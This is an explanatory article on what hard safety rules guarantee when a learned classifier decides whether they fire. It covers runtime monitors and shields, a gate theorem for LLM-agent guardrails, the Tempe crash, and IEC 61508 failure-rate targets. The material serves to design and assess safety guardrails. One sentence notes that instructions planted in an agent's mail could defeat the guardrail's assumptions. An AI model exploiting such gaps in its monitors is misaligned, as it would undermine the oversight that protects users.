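# What a hard safety rule guarantees when a learned classifier decides whether it fires

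## What a hard rule proves and what it takes for granted

A hard safety rule triggers a fixed protective action whenever a stated condition holds, whatever the rest of the system was about to do. Industry has long relied on such rules. For example, a press stops when a hand breaks the light beam in front of it, and a lift does not move while its doors are open. Engineers value these rules because they can check one line of logic in every case, which they cannot do for the whole machine. Designers now put the same kind of rule around systems that contain neural networks, and often a network also judges whether the rule's condition holds, such as whether a shape in a camera image is a person.

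Any hard rule has a condition in the world, a decision about whether the condition holds, and a protective action. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that constrain agents built on large language models, has much the same structure. An AgentSpec rule has an event that prompts a check, a set of predicate functions that each return true or false, and a sequence of enforcement functions that block or correct the agent's next step. Programmers can write the enforcement functions in ordinary code and test or prove them line by line, but they can't check a predicate this way if it needs a trained model to evaluate it.

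A driverless vehicle might carry pallets along warehouse aisles where people also walk. A neural network marks the people in each image from the vehicle's forward-facing camera, and when it marks one in the vehicle's path, a small controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a software assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list, never let one day's transfers to any recipient exceed a cap, and never send anything after the user has revoked its access. A guardrail, meaning a check outside the AI system that blocks, changes or escalates its inputs, outputs or actions, inspects each email and transfer before it goes out.

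A rule's trigger is the condition that makes the rule act, and a learned trigger is one that a trained model computes. A demand is an occasion when the dangerous condition really holds and the rule should act, such as when a person steps into the aisle or the agent drafts an email that would send a customer's passport number to a stranger. The safe state is one in which the hazard cannot cause harm, here a stopped vehicle or an unsent email. The safety function is the whole chain that brings the system to that state, which for the vehicle runs from the camera through the network and the controller to the brakes.

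A learned trigger can make two kinds of error. In a miss, the condition holds but the classifier outputs "no", so the rule does not fire. In a false alarm, the condition does not hold but the classifier outputs "yes", so the rule fires needlessly. Ray writes the miss rate as β, the probability of a "no" given that the condition holds, and the false-alarm rate as α, the probability of a "yes" given that it does not. The words "given that" matter because high overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate. If ten emails in a thousand contain personal data, a classifier that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time and has a miss rate of 100%.

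False alarms block legitimate work, and an operator who finds that intolerable will loosen the gate, which raises the miss rate. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 in 949 episodes to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### Monitors and shields

Computer scientists study hard rules for software under the name runtime enforcement. The basic device is the reference monitor, which Anderson described in 1972. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, lists three requirements for such a monitor: it gets control at every event that matters to the policy, it blocks any event that would violate the policy, and nobody can subvert it. These are already substantial assumptions. If the email agent can also post to a web form, but the guardrail covers only the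 email tool, the rule won't stop the agent from posting personal data to the form, however accurate the classifier is.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor can use only the steps the program has taken so far, and it must make any rejection after finitely many steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which in the technical sense are policies whose every violation appears in some finite history that no continuation can correct.

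Schneider's standard example is a ban on sending messages after the program has read a file. A machine with two states enforces it. The machine starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts one. By contrast, a policy that no user shall be denied a resource forever is not a safety property. However long a user has waited, access might still come later, so no finite history proves a violation. Adding a maximum waiting time makes the policy a safety property, because once a wait exceeds the maximum, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

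Schneider adds that no monitor can enforce some safety properties. A monitor can block the program's next step, but it cannot stop time from passing or, in the warehouse, stop a pedestrian from moving. A rule that fires only once a person is directly in front of a moving vehicle will fire too late to prevent a collision, even though it fires correctly.

Shields deal with this by planning ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed them for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield is built from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, both fixed in advance. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before anything abnormal is detectable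 at the edge.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, describes the calculation as a game between the agent and its environment. The calculation first marks the states that count as accidents. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until no more states can be added. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in unmarked states.

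Suppose a warehouse vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second, with a half-second delay before it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 3 metres before it stops, which takes 2.5 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 3.75 metres, so the controller has to brake whenever someone ahead is within 6.75 metres. Anyone can verify that distance given the speeds and the brakes, but the controller relies on the camera and the network to detect whether someone is within it.

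### What a gate can enforce if its information is perfect

Ray's paper states most precisely what enforcement achieves for agents that act through software tools. The agent proposes actions one at a time, and before each takes effect, a gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. The gate's decision may depend on the actions already committed, the proposed action, and a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, written Π, supplied by an oracle, a source that is always right.

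A policy *P* is a set of permitted action sequences. A bad prefix is a finite history from which no continuation leads back into *P*, and Good(*P*) is the set of histories that contain no bad prefix. Ray asks two things of a gate. It must be sound, so that no stream of proposals, however perverse, ever results in a bad prefix among the committed actions. It must also be transparent, so that a stream of proposals that complies with the policy passes through unaltered. (Soundness alone is cheap, since a gate that blocks everything has it.) The theorem then reads, for any policy that permits at least one sequence:

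*P* is enforceable by a deterministic gate if and only if *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π].

RA[𝒯; Π] is the class of policies whose good histories a register automaton can recognise. A register automaton is a machine with finitely many control states, some memory slots and some counters. 𝒯 is the set of tests it may apply to the data in an action, and Π supplies the oracle's answers. A gate can enforce a policy exactly when every violation shows in a finite history and a register automaton can recognise the good histories, provided that the oracle's answers are true.

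One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would put the automaton in a bad state. This gate prevents every bad prefix and never blocks a compliant stream. The other half assumes that *P* is not a safety property. There is then a forbidden infinite sequence, every finite prefix of which could still be extended into a permitted one. At each step, the gate cannot distinguish this sequence from a compliant run, so a transparent gate must allow the step. It therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, which means it is not sound.

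Ray's example of an unenforceable policy is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it could interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. An edit automaton, from older theory, would hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived. Edit automata can suppress actions and insert them later, and *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) recounts how researchers moved to them from monitors that can only halt a program. Ray's gate can't hold the payment back in this way, because it must decide on each irreversible action before that action commits.

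The assistant's payment cap fits the theorem well. The gate keeps one counter for each recipient and day. When the agent proposes to transfer an amount *v*, the gate adds *v* to the sum already spent and allows the transfer only if the total is at most the cap *c*. With a cap of 1,000 and 800 already spent, the gate allows a transfer of 150 but blocks one of 300. None of this requires an estimate. The gate does need a trusted clock to determine the day and an amount field that matches what the bank will transfer, but these are ordinary engineering matters. Revocation is simpler still, because the gate needs to store only one bit.

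The personal-data rule differs from the cap because nobody can reliably tell whether its condition holds. Its logical form is, if anything, simpler. If Π includes a bit for "this email contains personal data", the gate blocks whenever the bit is 1 and the recipient is not on the list, and the theorem applies without change. To set that bit, a pattern match will find a sixteen-digit card number but miss "the new hire in the Leeds office, the one who is back from surgery", which is health information about someone any colleague could identify. Only a person or a trained model can judge such cases by their meaning, and either can be wrong.

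### The conditional guarantee

For a rule with a learned trigger, an engineer can therefore prove only that the protective action follows if the classifier reports the condition. The system's users want the action to follow whenever the condition holds, which also depends on the classifier detecting the condition every time.

It is worth writing the gap down as a probability. Let *D* be a demand and *M* a miss. A report that comes too late for the brakes counts as a miss, and so does an undetected camera fault that leaves the rule silent. Let *F* be a failure of the logic or the actuator, such as a software bug or a worn brake, and let *U* be an unprotected demand, in which the danger is real and the system does not reach its safe state in time. The implication that the engineer has proved means that if there is no miss and no failure of logic or actuator, the action follows. Turned round,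 an unprotected demand requires at least one of the two. Hence

Pr(*U* | *D*) ≤ Pr(*M* | *D*) + Pr(*F* | *D*).

The inequality holds even if the two kinds of failure are not independent, because the probability that at least one of two events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. The rule does nothing on a miss, so Pr(*U* | *D*) is at least Pr(*M* | *D*) unless another safeguard intervenes.

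Suppose that the network misses one person in a hundred and that the controller and brakes fail once in a hundred thousand demands. The chance of an unprotected demand is then between 1% and 1.001%. A flawless formal proof of the controller and brakes that never wear would remove at most 0.001 percentage points, and the 1% from the network would remain. Ray gives the chance of at least one miss in *H* independent demands as 1 − (1 − β)^*H*, where β is the miss rate. For a miss rate of 1% and a hundred demands, that chance is 63%. Industrial standards set their limits for the whole safety function (IEC 61508 does so in bands called safety integrity levels), so the classifier's misses count toward the limit however reliable the controller is.

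Researchers who build shields accept this limit. The review of shielding acknowledges that a shield cannot ensure "that an object is correctly classified by a vision system". *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) considers a controller proven safe under perfect observation, and notes that the proof no longer covers the system when the observations come from a neural network whose readings vary with the surroundings. In its example, a car leaves its lane because its lane detection is faulty in fog.

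One response is to design the shield to account for the classifier's errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, calibrated to contain the true state with a probability the user chooses. The shield then restricts the agent's actions according to that set, and its guarantee is only as strong as the chosen probability.

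Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead use labelled data to estimate a range for each of the network's error rates, and permit an action only if it is probably safe under every combination of rates within those ranges. Their numerical example can be applied to the warehouse. Suppose the controller estimates the chance that the aisle is clear at between 40% and 60%. The network reports "clear" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the aisle is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 when someone is in it. After one report of "clear", Bayes' rule puts the chance that the aisle is clear between 54% and 87%. A shield that requires at least a 60% chance must use the lower figure, so it keeps the vehicle where it is.

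This improves on a rule that treats the network's output as fact, but the guarantee is still conditional. Scarbro and Mangal's theorem holds if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, which their method ensures with high probability over the data it learned from. An engineer who adopts such a shield no longer has to assume that the classifier is right, but does have to assume that its error rates in service match those in the data. This new assumption is far more plausible, and an assessor can at least examine it.

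### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving system, which was in control at the time. The human operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

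Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip. But the decision to brake depended on whether the object's predicted path crossed the vehicle's own, not just on whether an object was there. The prediction depended on how the software had classified the object. The software assumed that an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. The software refined these predictions using the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed.

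| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
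| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert; plan for a gradual slowdown |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, and her earlier positions would have shown this, but the system discarded them each time it relabeled her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered such people.

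For more than four seconds, the trigger was false even though the danger was real. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, according to a rough calculation from the software's braking limits (7 metres per second squared, building up at 5 metres per second cubed). By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software finally placed her in the car's path, no braking within those limits could have prevented the collision.

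The classification was only partly to blame. Uber had programmed the system to hold back for one second after it recognised an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. After that second, the system would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision, not merely to make it less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. In the inequality, the late recognition belongs to *M* and the suppressed braking to *F*. The two had a common origin, because Uber weakened the protective action out of fear of the classifier's false alarms.

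Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar operated on the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking rule but left out the miss term.

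After the crash, Uber changed both how its software interpreted objects and how it braked. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. It also braked as hard as its limits permitted, even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

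## Setting a failure-rate target for the trigger

Nearly every time the classifier misses a situation that calls for the rule, that situation goes unprotected, so an engineer has to decide how rare misses must be. Benchmark accuracy doesn't settle this, because the acceptable miss rate depends on how often the rule is needed. One miss in a thousand may be acceptable for a rule needed twice a year but far too many for one needed every few minutes. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, starts from the harm and works back to a target failure rate.

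Its main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the date for the next one. Many industries use their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants, ISO 26262 for cars, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machinery.

### From the hazard to a tolerable rate

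The engineer takes one hazard at a time, such as "the vehicle runs into a person on foot", and estimates how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 13849 uses a short decision tree to convert these estimates into one of five performance levels. IFA (2017), a guide to the standard from the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, explains the tree. A warehouse vehicle can maim or kill, people walk near it all shift, and they can usually step aside because it moves slowly, so the tree gives performance level d, the second strictest.

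The tree is quick to use, but it does not show the rate of harm that someone has decided to accept. CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a European technical report on the reasoning behind such tools, treats that rate as a separate quantity, with its own limit for each severity of harm. No calculation can supply the limit. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), the highest tolerable risk of death for a worker in a large British industrial plant is 10⁻³ a year, and the target is 10⁻⁶. An engineer who picks a limit in that thousandfold range is judging how much risk to other people's lives is acceptable, and later calculations will not correct that judgement.

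The next step is to account for everything else that reduces the risk. IFA's guide gives priority to designing the hazard out, then to safeguards, and allows reliance on instructions and warnings only in exceptional cases. A fence between the walkway and the aisle reduces the number of encounters, and a lower speed limit makes each one less dangerous. The safety function must provide the remaining risk reduction.

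For a function that acts rarely, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the basic relation:

*h* = *d* × PFDavg.

Here *d* is the rate of demands, *h* is the rate of hazardous events that the function fails to prevent, and PFDavg is the average probability that the function fails when a demand comes. The probability is averaged over time because a part can break unnoticed and stay broken until the next test, so the chance of failure rises between tests. Once the engineer sets a tolerable *h*, PFDavg can be at most *h*/*d*.

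*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) applies this to a flare system, which burns off gas when the pressure in a plant climbs too high. An instrumented valve should open first. If it doesn't, a mechanical element should open at a slightly higher pressure. Both may fail together at most once in 10,000 years, and the paper's figures imply that the mechanical element fails on one demand in a hundred. With two demands a year, the valve may therefore fail on at most one demand in 200, since 2 × 1/200 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁴. With twenty demands a year, the limit drops to one in 2,000.

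This multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently of each other and of whatever caused the demand. According to Omron's text, a shared cause will push the hazard rate above the calculated figure. For example, if the email agent uses the same language model to draft emails and to check them for personal data, a misunderstanding that leads the model to write a violating email can also make it miss the violation.

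### The safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one permitted band for PFDavg and another for PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PLs) from a to e and defines them by PFH alone, because it covers only functions with frequent or continuous demand. The current edition (ISO, 2023) includes a clause on how the two scales correspond.

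| SIL | PFDavg | PFH (per hour) | Corresponding PL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | None |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | c (below 3 × 10⁻⁶) and b |
| None | | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a |

PFDavg suits a function that acts at most once a year, which the standards call low-demand mode. Intertek (2026) points out that such a function may sit idle for years, so what matters is whether it works when needed. PFH suits continuous mode, where the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. High-demand mode lies between the two, with more than one demand a year. IEC 61508 uses PFH there, but Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511 permits either measure and offers no guidance on which to choose.

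The choice between PFDavg and PFH can change the required SIL. In the flare example, PFDavg puts the valve in SIL 2 at two demands a year and SIL 3 at twenty. Expressed as PFH, the same tolerable rate allows one dangerous valve failure in a hundred years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1 at any demand rate.

The discrepancy comes from an assumption about hardware. A valve sticks at a rate that depends little on how often the plant uses it, and then it stays stuck. If demands are frequent, the next one exposes the fault, so hazardous events occur at roughly the rate at which valves stick. But a classifier is no more broken after missing one person than it was before, and each new person is another chance to miss. Its dangerous failures per hour therefore rise in proportion to the demands per hour, so a PFH for a learned trigger is meaningless without a stated demand rate.

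More frequent testing won't help either. It lowers a valve's PFDavg because it finds a stuck valve sooner, but testing a classifier doesn't change its miss rate.

### Why a measured rate does not earn a SIL

Engineers distinguish random hardware failures, which come from wear or chance and have a measurable rate, from systematic failures, which come from flaws in specification, design or training and recur whenever the same circumstances do. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, although the failure-rate bands appear to cover both kinds. It allows a developer to treat the target as achieved if the system meets all the standard's requirements, including those on how people specify, build, check and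 manage it.

In *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, an engineer's account from the SLAC accelerator laboratory, Carrone (2016) says that nobody can show that a software-based system has met the target hourly failure rates. For software, the targets instead determine how rigorous development must be. SIL 1 requires documented and repeatable processes, thorough verification and independent assessment, and each higher level adds requirements. Carrone admits that good processes do not necessarily achieve the target failure rate.

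Besides the numerical target, ABB's *SIL Methodology* lists architectural constraints (rules about structure) and systematic capability (a grade for how well an element's development guards against systematic failure). According to Lundteigen and colleagues, IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode to tolerate one hardware fault but doesn't require this of a low-demand SIL 2 function.

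Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a NASA study of aircraft systems, argues that a network's misses can have a rate even though they are systematic failures. A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so it is either right or wrong on that image. But the images arrive by chance, so the network's failure probability is the share of images it gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs. Pai acknowledges that putting this probability in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, departs from conventional practice in aviation.

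Pai's definition seems sound, but it ties the number to a particular mix of inputs. A miss rate depends on both the network and its operating conditions, just as a brake's stopping distance depends on both the brake and the road. The definition also doesn't resolve Carrone's objection, which concerns measurement. Even an engineer who establishes that a camera system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours has met only one condition of SIL 2.

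### From a rate per hour to a miss probability

Let *L* be the PFH limit and *D* the number of demands per hour. If the classifier misses each demand with probability *p*, the expected number of misses per hour is *D* × *p*. To keep that within *L*, the engineer needs

*p* ≤ *L*/*D*.

The expected number is the same whether or not the misses are independent, so the formula survives even if they come in clusters.

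Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, proposed this criterion for learned components. They took it from IEC TS 62998-1 (*Safety of machinery*, 2019), a technical specification for sensors that protect people, and wrote it as *P* > 1 − *L*/*D*, where *P* is the probability of an acceptable output. They reasoned that a network's outputs scatter with the environment, as a sensor's readings do, so the same test could serve for both. They noted that few engineers yet used the specification and that each industry would have to discuss whether it applied. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026; Slovenian for "Safety of machinery"), a draft that would make the specification a full standard, has a table of minimum decision probabilities at high demand rates.

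Morikawa and Matsubara consider a network that estimates distance. At SIL 3, they require its error to stay within the safe range with probability 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations either side, so a network whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres needs a margin of 56 centimetres. The assumption of a normal distribution is the weak point, because a network that mistakes a reflection for a person can be wrong by metres, and an engineer who fits the distribution to its everyday errors will not anticipate that.

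The specification's ready-made figures also imply a demand rate. Its performance class D allows a miss probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and class E allows a tenth of that. Dividing the upper limits of SIL 2 and SIL 3 by these respective figures gives four demands an hour in both cases. A vehicle that meets people more often needs a stricter target than the table gives, so the engineer should divide the SIL limit by the site's own demand rate.

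### What counts as one demand

Treating each camera image as a separate demand gives a very different answer, because a camera produces many images of the same person. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) did this to show how far image classifiers then were from industrial standards. At ten images a second, a classifier must be right 99.999997% of the time to fail less than once in a thousand hours, and the best classifiers of the day got more than 1% of images wrong on the standard ImageNet test. The comparison was a useful warning, but it counts every wrong image as a dangerous failure. If a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second misses a distant person in one image and detects them a tenth of a second later, it has travelled only 20 centimetres in between.

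Pai's aircraft example works in the opposite direction, from a requirement on the whole system to one on a single image. The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "no entry" signs and warn the crew. The safety assessment rates a malfunction of the warning as minor, and civil aviation permits minor malfunctions at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the detector fails to report. Since an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

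The detector gets twelve images of each sign and confirms the sign if at least six show a detection. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network therefore appears to satisfy a requirement of at most one failure in 5,000, even though it misses the sign in one image in ten. Under the same independence assumption, the highest miss rate per image that would still pass is about 0.124.

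The calculated figure assumes that misses are independent, but twelve images taken within seconds share the same glare, dirt on the lens and odd angle. In the extreme case where the network misses either all twelve or none, the chance of missing the sign is 0.1, about 2,000 times the calculated figure. It is safer to set the target for the whole encounter, from the moment the person comes into range to the last moment when braking would still help, and to treat any per-image figure as a design aid.

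### The vehicle's target

Suppose the warehouse accepts one serious injury from this hazard in 2,500 years of service by a single vehicle, or one in fifty years across a fleet of fifty. At 4,000 working hours a year, that is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. If people step clear in nine out of ten encounters in which the vehicle fails to stop, the safety function can fail dangerously up to 10⁻⁶ times per hour and still meet the target. This rate is the upper limit of SIL 2 and PL d, the levels the decision tree also assigned to the vehicle. The manufacturer may not be free to set its own target, because ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, fixes a performance level for each safety function (TÜV Rheinland, 2021).

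With ten encounters an hour, the permitted miss probability is 10⁻⁶/10 = 10⁻⁷, or one person in ten million. A network that missed one person in a hundred would leave somebody unprotected every ten hours on average.

However, the network can use only part of the allowed failure rate. In its product documentation, Schneider Electric adds the PFH values of every part in the chain and compares the total with the limit. If the controller and brakes account for 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 7 × 10⁻⁷ remains for detection.

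A second detector relaxes the target a great deal. Suppose a laser scanner also stops the vehicle and catches 99% of the people whom the network misses. The scanner does nothing for the brakes, since both detectors rely on them, so the engineer subtracts the brakes' share first and applies the credit only to detection. If *F* is the rate for the shared controller and brakes, and *s* is the probability that the scanner fails given that the network has missed, then

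*p* ≤ (*L* − *F*) / (*D* × *s*).

| Assumptions | Permitted miss probability |
| --- | --- |
| Network has the whole allowance | 10⁻⁷ |
| Controller and brakes take 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same, with a scanner that catches 99% of the network's misses | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The same, with fences that cut encounters from ten an hour to two | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The network's target in the last row is 500 times looser than in the second, even though the network is the same. Testing it would take tens of thousands of faultless encounters instead of tens of millions. But this only works if the scanner catches 99% of the people the network misses. If both detectors struggle with someone crouching behind a pallet, a scanner that catches 99% of people in general may catch far fewer of those the network misses.

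An average over encounters can also hide differences in risk between workers. If all the network's misses involved one worker in fifty, perhaps because of an unusual jacket or a wheelchair, that worker would face fifty times the average risk. Limits such as the British ones apply to an individual worker, so the engineer should check that the target is met for the people the network is worst at detecting.

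### The email agent's target

The agent drafts 100 emails a day that would violate the personal-data rule, or 36,500 a year. If the company tolerates one leak a year, the classifier may miss at most one in 36,500, a miss rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Demands come about four times an hour, so the hourly column of IEC 61508 is the right one to use. One leak a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. Calling this figure "SIL 4" because it falls in that level's PFDavg band as a probability per demand would be seriously misleading. The standard is also mainly about harm to people and the environment, but the company can still use its arithmetic without claiming a SIL.

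Other protections also change this figure. Suppose the company holds outgoing mail for ten minutes while a separate review catches nine in ten of the violating emails that the guardrail let through. Ten such emails a year may then reach the review. If the company reserves two of the ten for software faults and outages in the guardrail, the classifier may miss 8/36,500, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The review, unlike the vehicle's scanner, covers every way the guardrail can fail, so the credit applies to the faults and outages as well.

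A limit of one leak a year is too coarse if some leaks are far worse than others, because a classifier could meet it even if the one email it missed each year contained a whole customer database. Suppose one violating email a day has such a database attached, and the company would accept leaking one once in a thousand years. The classifier may then miss at most 0.001/365 of those emails, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is a tenth of the overall target.

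### The false-alarm target

Suppose the company's agents send a million emails a day, of which the same 100 violate the rule. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guardrail blocks about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless emails every day. Even if it also catches all 100 violating emails, only about one in a hundred blocked emails violates the rule. Checking the blocked emails at a minute each would occupy 21 full-time reviewers, who would soon learn that the right decision is nearly always to release the email.

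An engineer can set the false-alarm target the same way as the other target, by dividing the number of needless blocks the business can tolerate by the number of harmless cases. Allowing 100 needless blocks a day among 999,900 harmless cases gives a rate of about 10⁻⁴. If the vehicle makes ten decisions a second and is allowed one needless stop per eight-hour shift, the target is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ false alarms per decision, assuming each false alarm causes a separate stop.

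The guardrail has to meet its miss and false-alarm targets at the same threshold. Most classifiers produce a score, and the rule fires when the score passes the threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but adds misses. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless emails and 6.36 for violating ones. At a threshold of 2.33, the guardrail meets its miss target but blocks 1% of harmless mail. If an operator responds to complaints by raising the threshold to 3.72, the false-alarm rate falls to the tolerable 10⁻⁴. But the miss rate rises to about 0.4%, and the company can expect 150 leaks a year instead of one.

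Switching the rule off is even worse. At 100 violating emails a day, about 14 minutes of bypass uses up the year's allowance. Machinery engineers have long dealt with this problem, and IFA's guide lists defeating safeguards among the foreseeable misuses that a designer must consider. It also requires a check that protective measures do not make the machine harder to use. At Uber, the designers themselves loosened the rule in response to false alarms, by adding a one-second delay before emergency braking. A false-alarm target is therefore part of the safety requirement, because the miss rate that matters is the one at the threshold people will tolerate.

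### Tasks with many steps

A customer may prefer a limit per task: the chance of any leak during a task of *H* steps must be at most *δ*. If the classifier misses with probability at most *p* at each step, the probabilities add up, as in the bound on an unprotected demand, to at most *H* × *p* for the whole task. It is therefore enough to require

*p* ≤ *δ*/*H*.

For a task of 50 steps and a tolerance of one in a thousand, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per step. If the steps are independent, the exact limit is 2.001 × 10⁻⁵, so the simple rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. The gap is larger when misses tend to occur together. For example, a classifier may miss one customer's name at every step or at none, and the chance of at least one miss is then closer to *p* than to *H* × *p*. The engineer can also divide *δ* unevenly, giving a larger share to the steps that are harder to judge, as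 long as the shares add up to no more than *δ*.

The per-step limit *δ*/*H* treats every step as a demand, which can be very pessimistic. Suppose the million daily emails come from 50,000 tasks of 20 emails each. One leak a year is then one in 18.25 million tasks, so *δ* is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and *δ*/*H* is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. The earlier calculation allowed 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the same leak a year. That limit is 10,000 times higher because it counts only the emails that violate the safety rule, which are one in 10,000. An engineer can justify the higher limit only if that share stays the same, and an attacker who can plant instructions in the agent's incoming mail may be able to raise it at will.

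## How a conventional safety sensor earns its rating

Factories have long used safety sensors with ratings stricter than the warehouse vehicle needs. A common one is the light curtain, which has a column of light emitters on one side of a press's opening and a matching column of receivers on the other. If a hand interrupts a beam, the curtain switches off its output and the press stops. The manufacturer has to show that the curtain detects any object above a declared size under stated conditions. It also has to show that the electronics will rarely fail in a way that prevents detection, and the failure rate on the data sheet covers only these electronic failures.

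### Detecting a cylinder

The IEC 61496 series covers sensors that detect people without touching them, with a general part and further parts for particular technologies. The part on light curtains distinguishes types 2, 3 and 4 by how they perform when faults occur or their surroundings interfere. A type 2 curtain needs only one switched output and a periodic test of each beam. Types 3 and 4 need two outputs, and a type 4 curtain must stay safe even if undetected faults accumulate. A designer would normally choose type 4 for a press, because it can crush a hand and its operator may reach into it all day. Rockwell Automation offers its type 4 curtain for uses up to SIL 3 and PL e.

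A curtain's detection capability is the diameter of an opaque cylinder that will trigger it anywhere in the detection zone. For the simplest design, with narrow parallel beams at equal spacing, IEC gives the formula

*d* = *P* + *ø*,

where *P* is the distance between the centres of neighbouring beams and *ø* is the diameter of a lens. With 6-millimetre lenses spaced 8 millimetres apart, *d* is 14 millimetres, about the width of a finger. From the near edge of one lens to the far edge of the next is exactly 14 millimetres, so a cylinder of that width that just fails to cover the first lens must cover the second. One line of geometry therefore covers every position of the cylinder.

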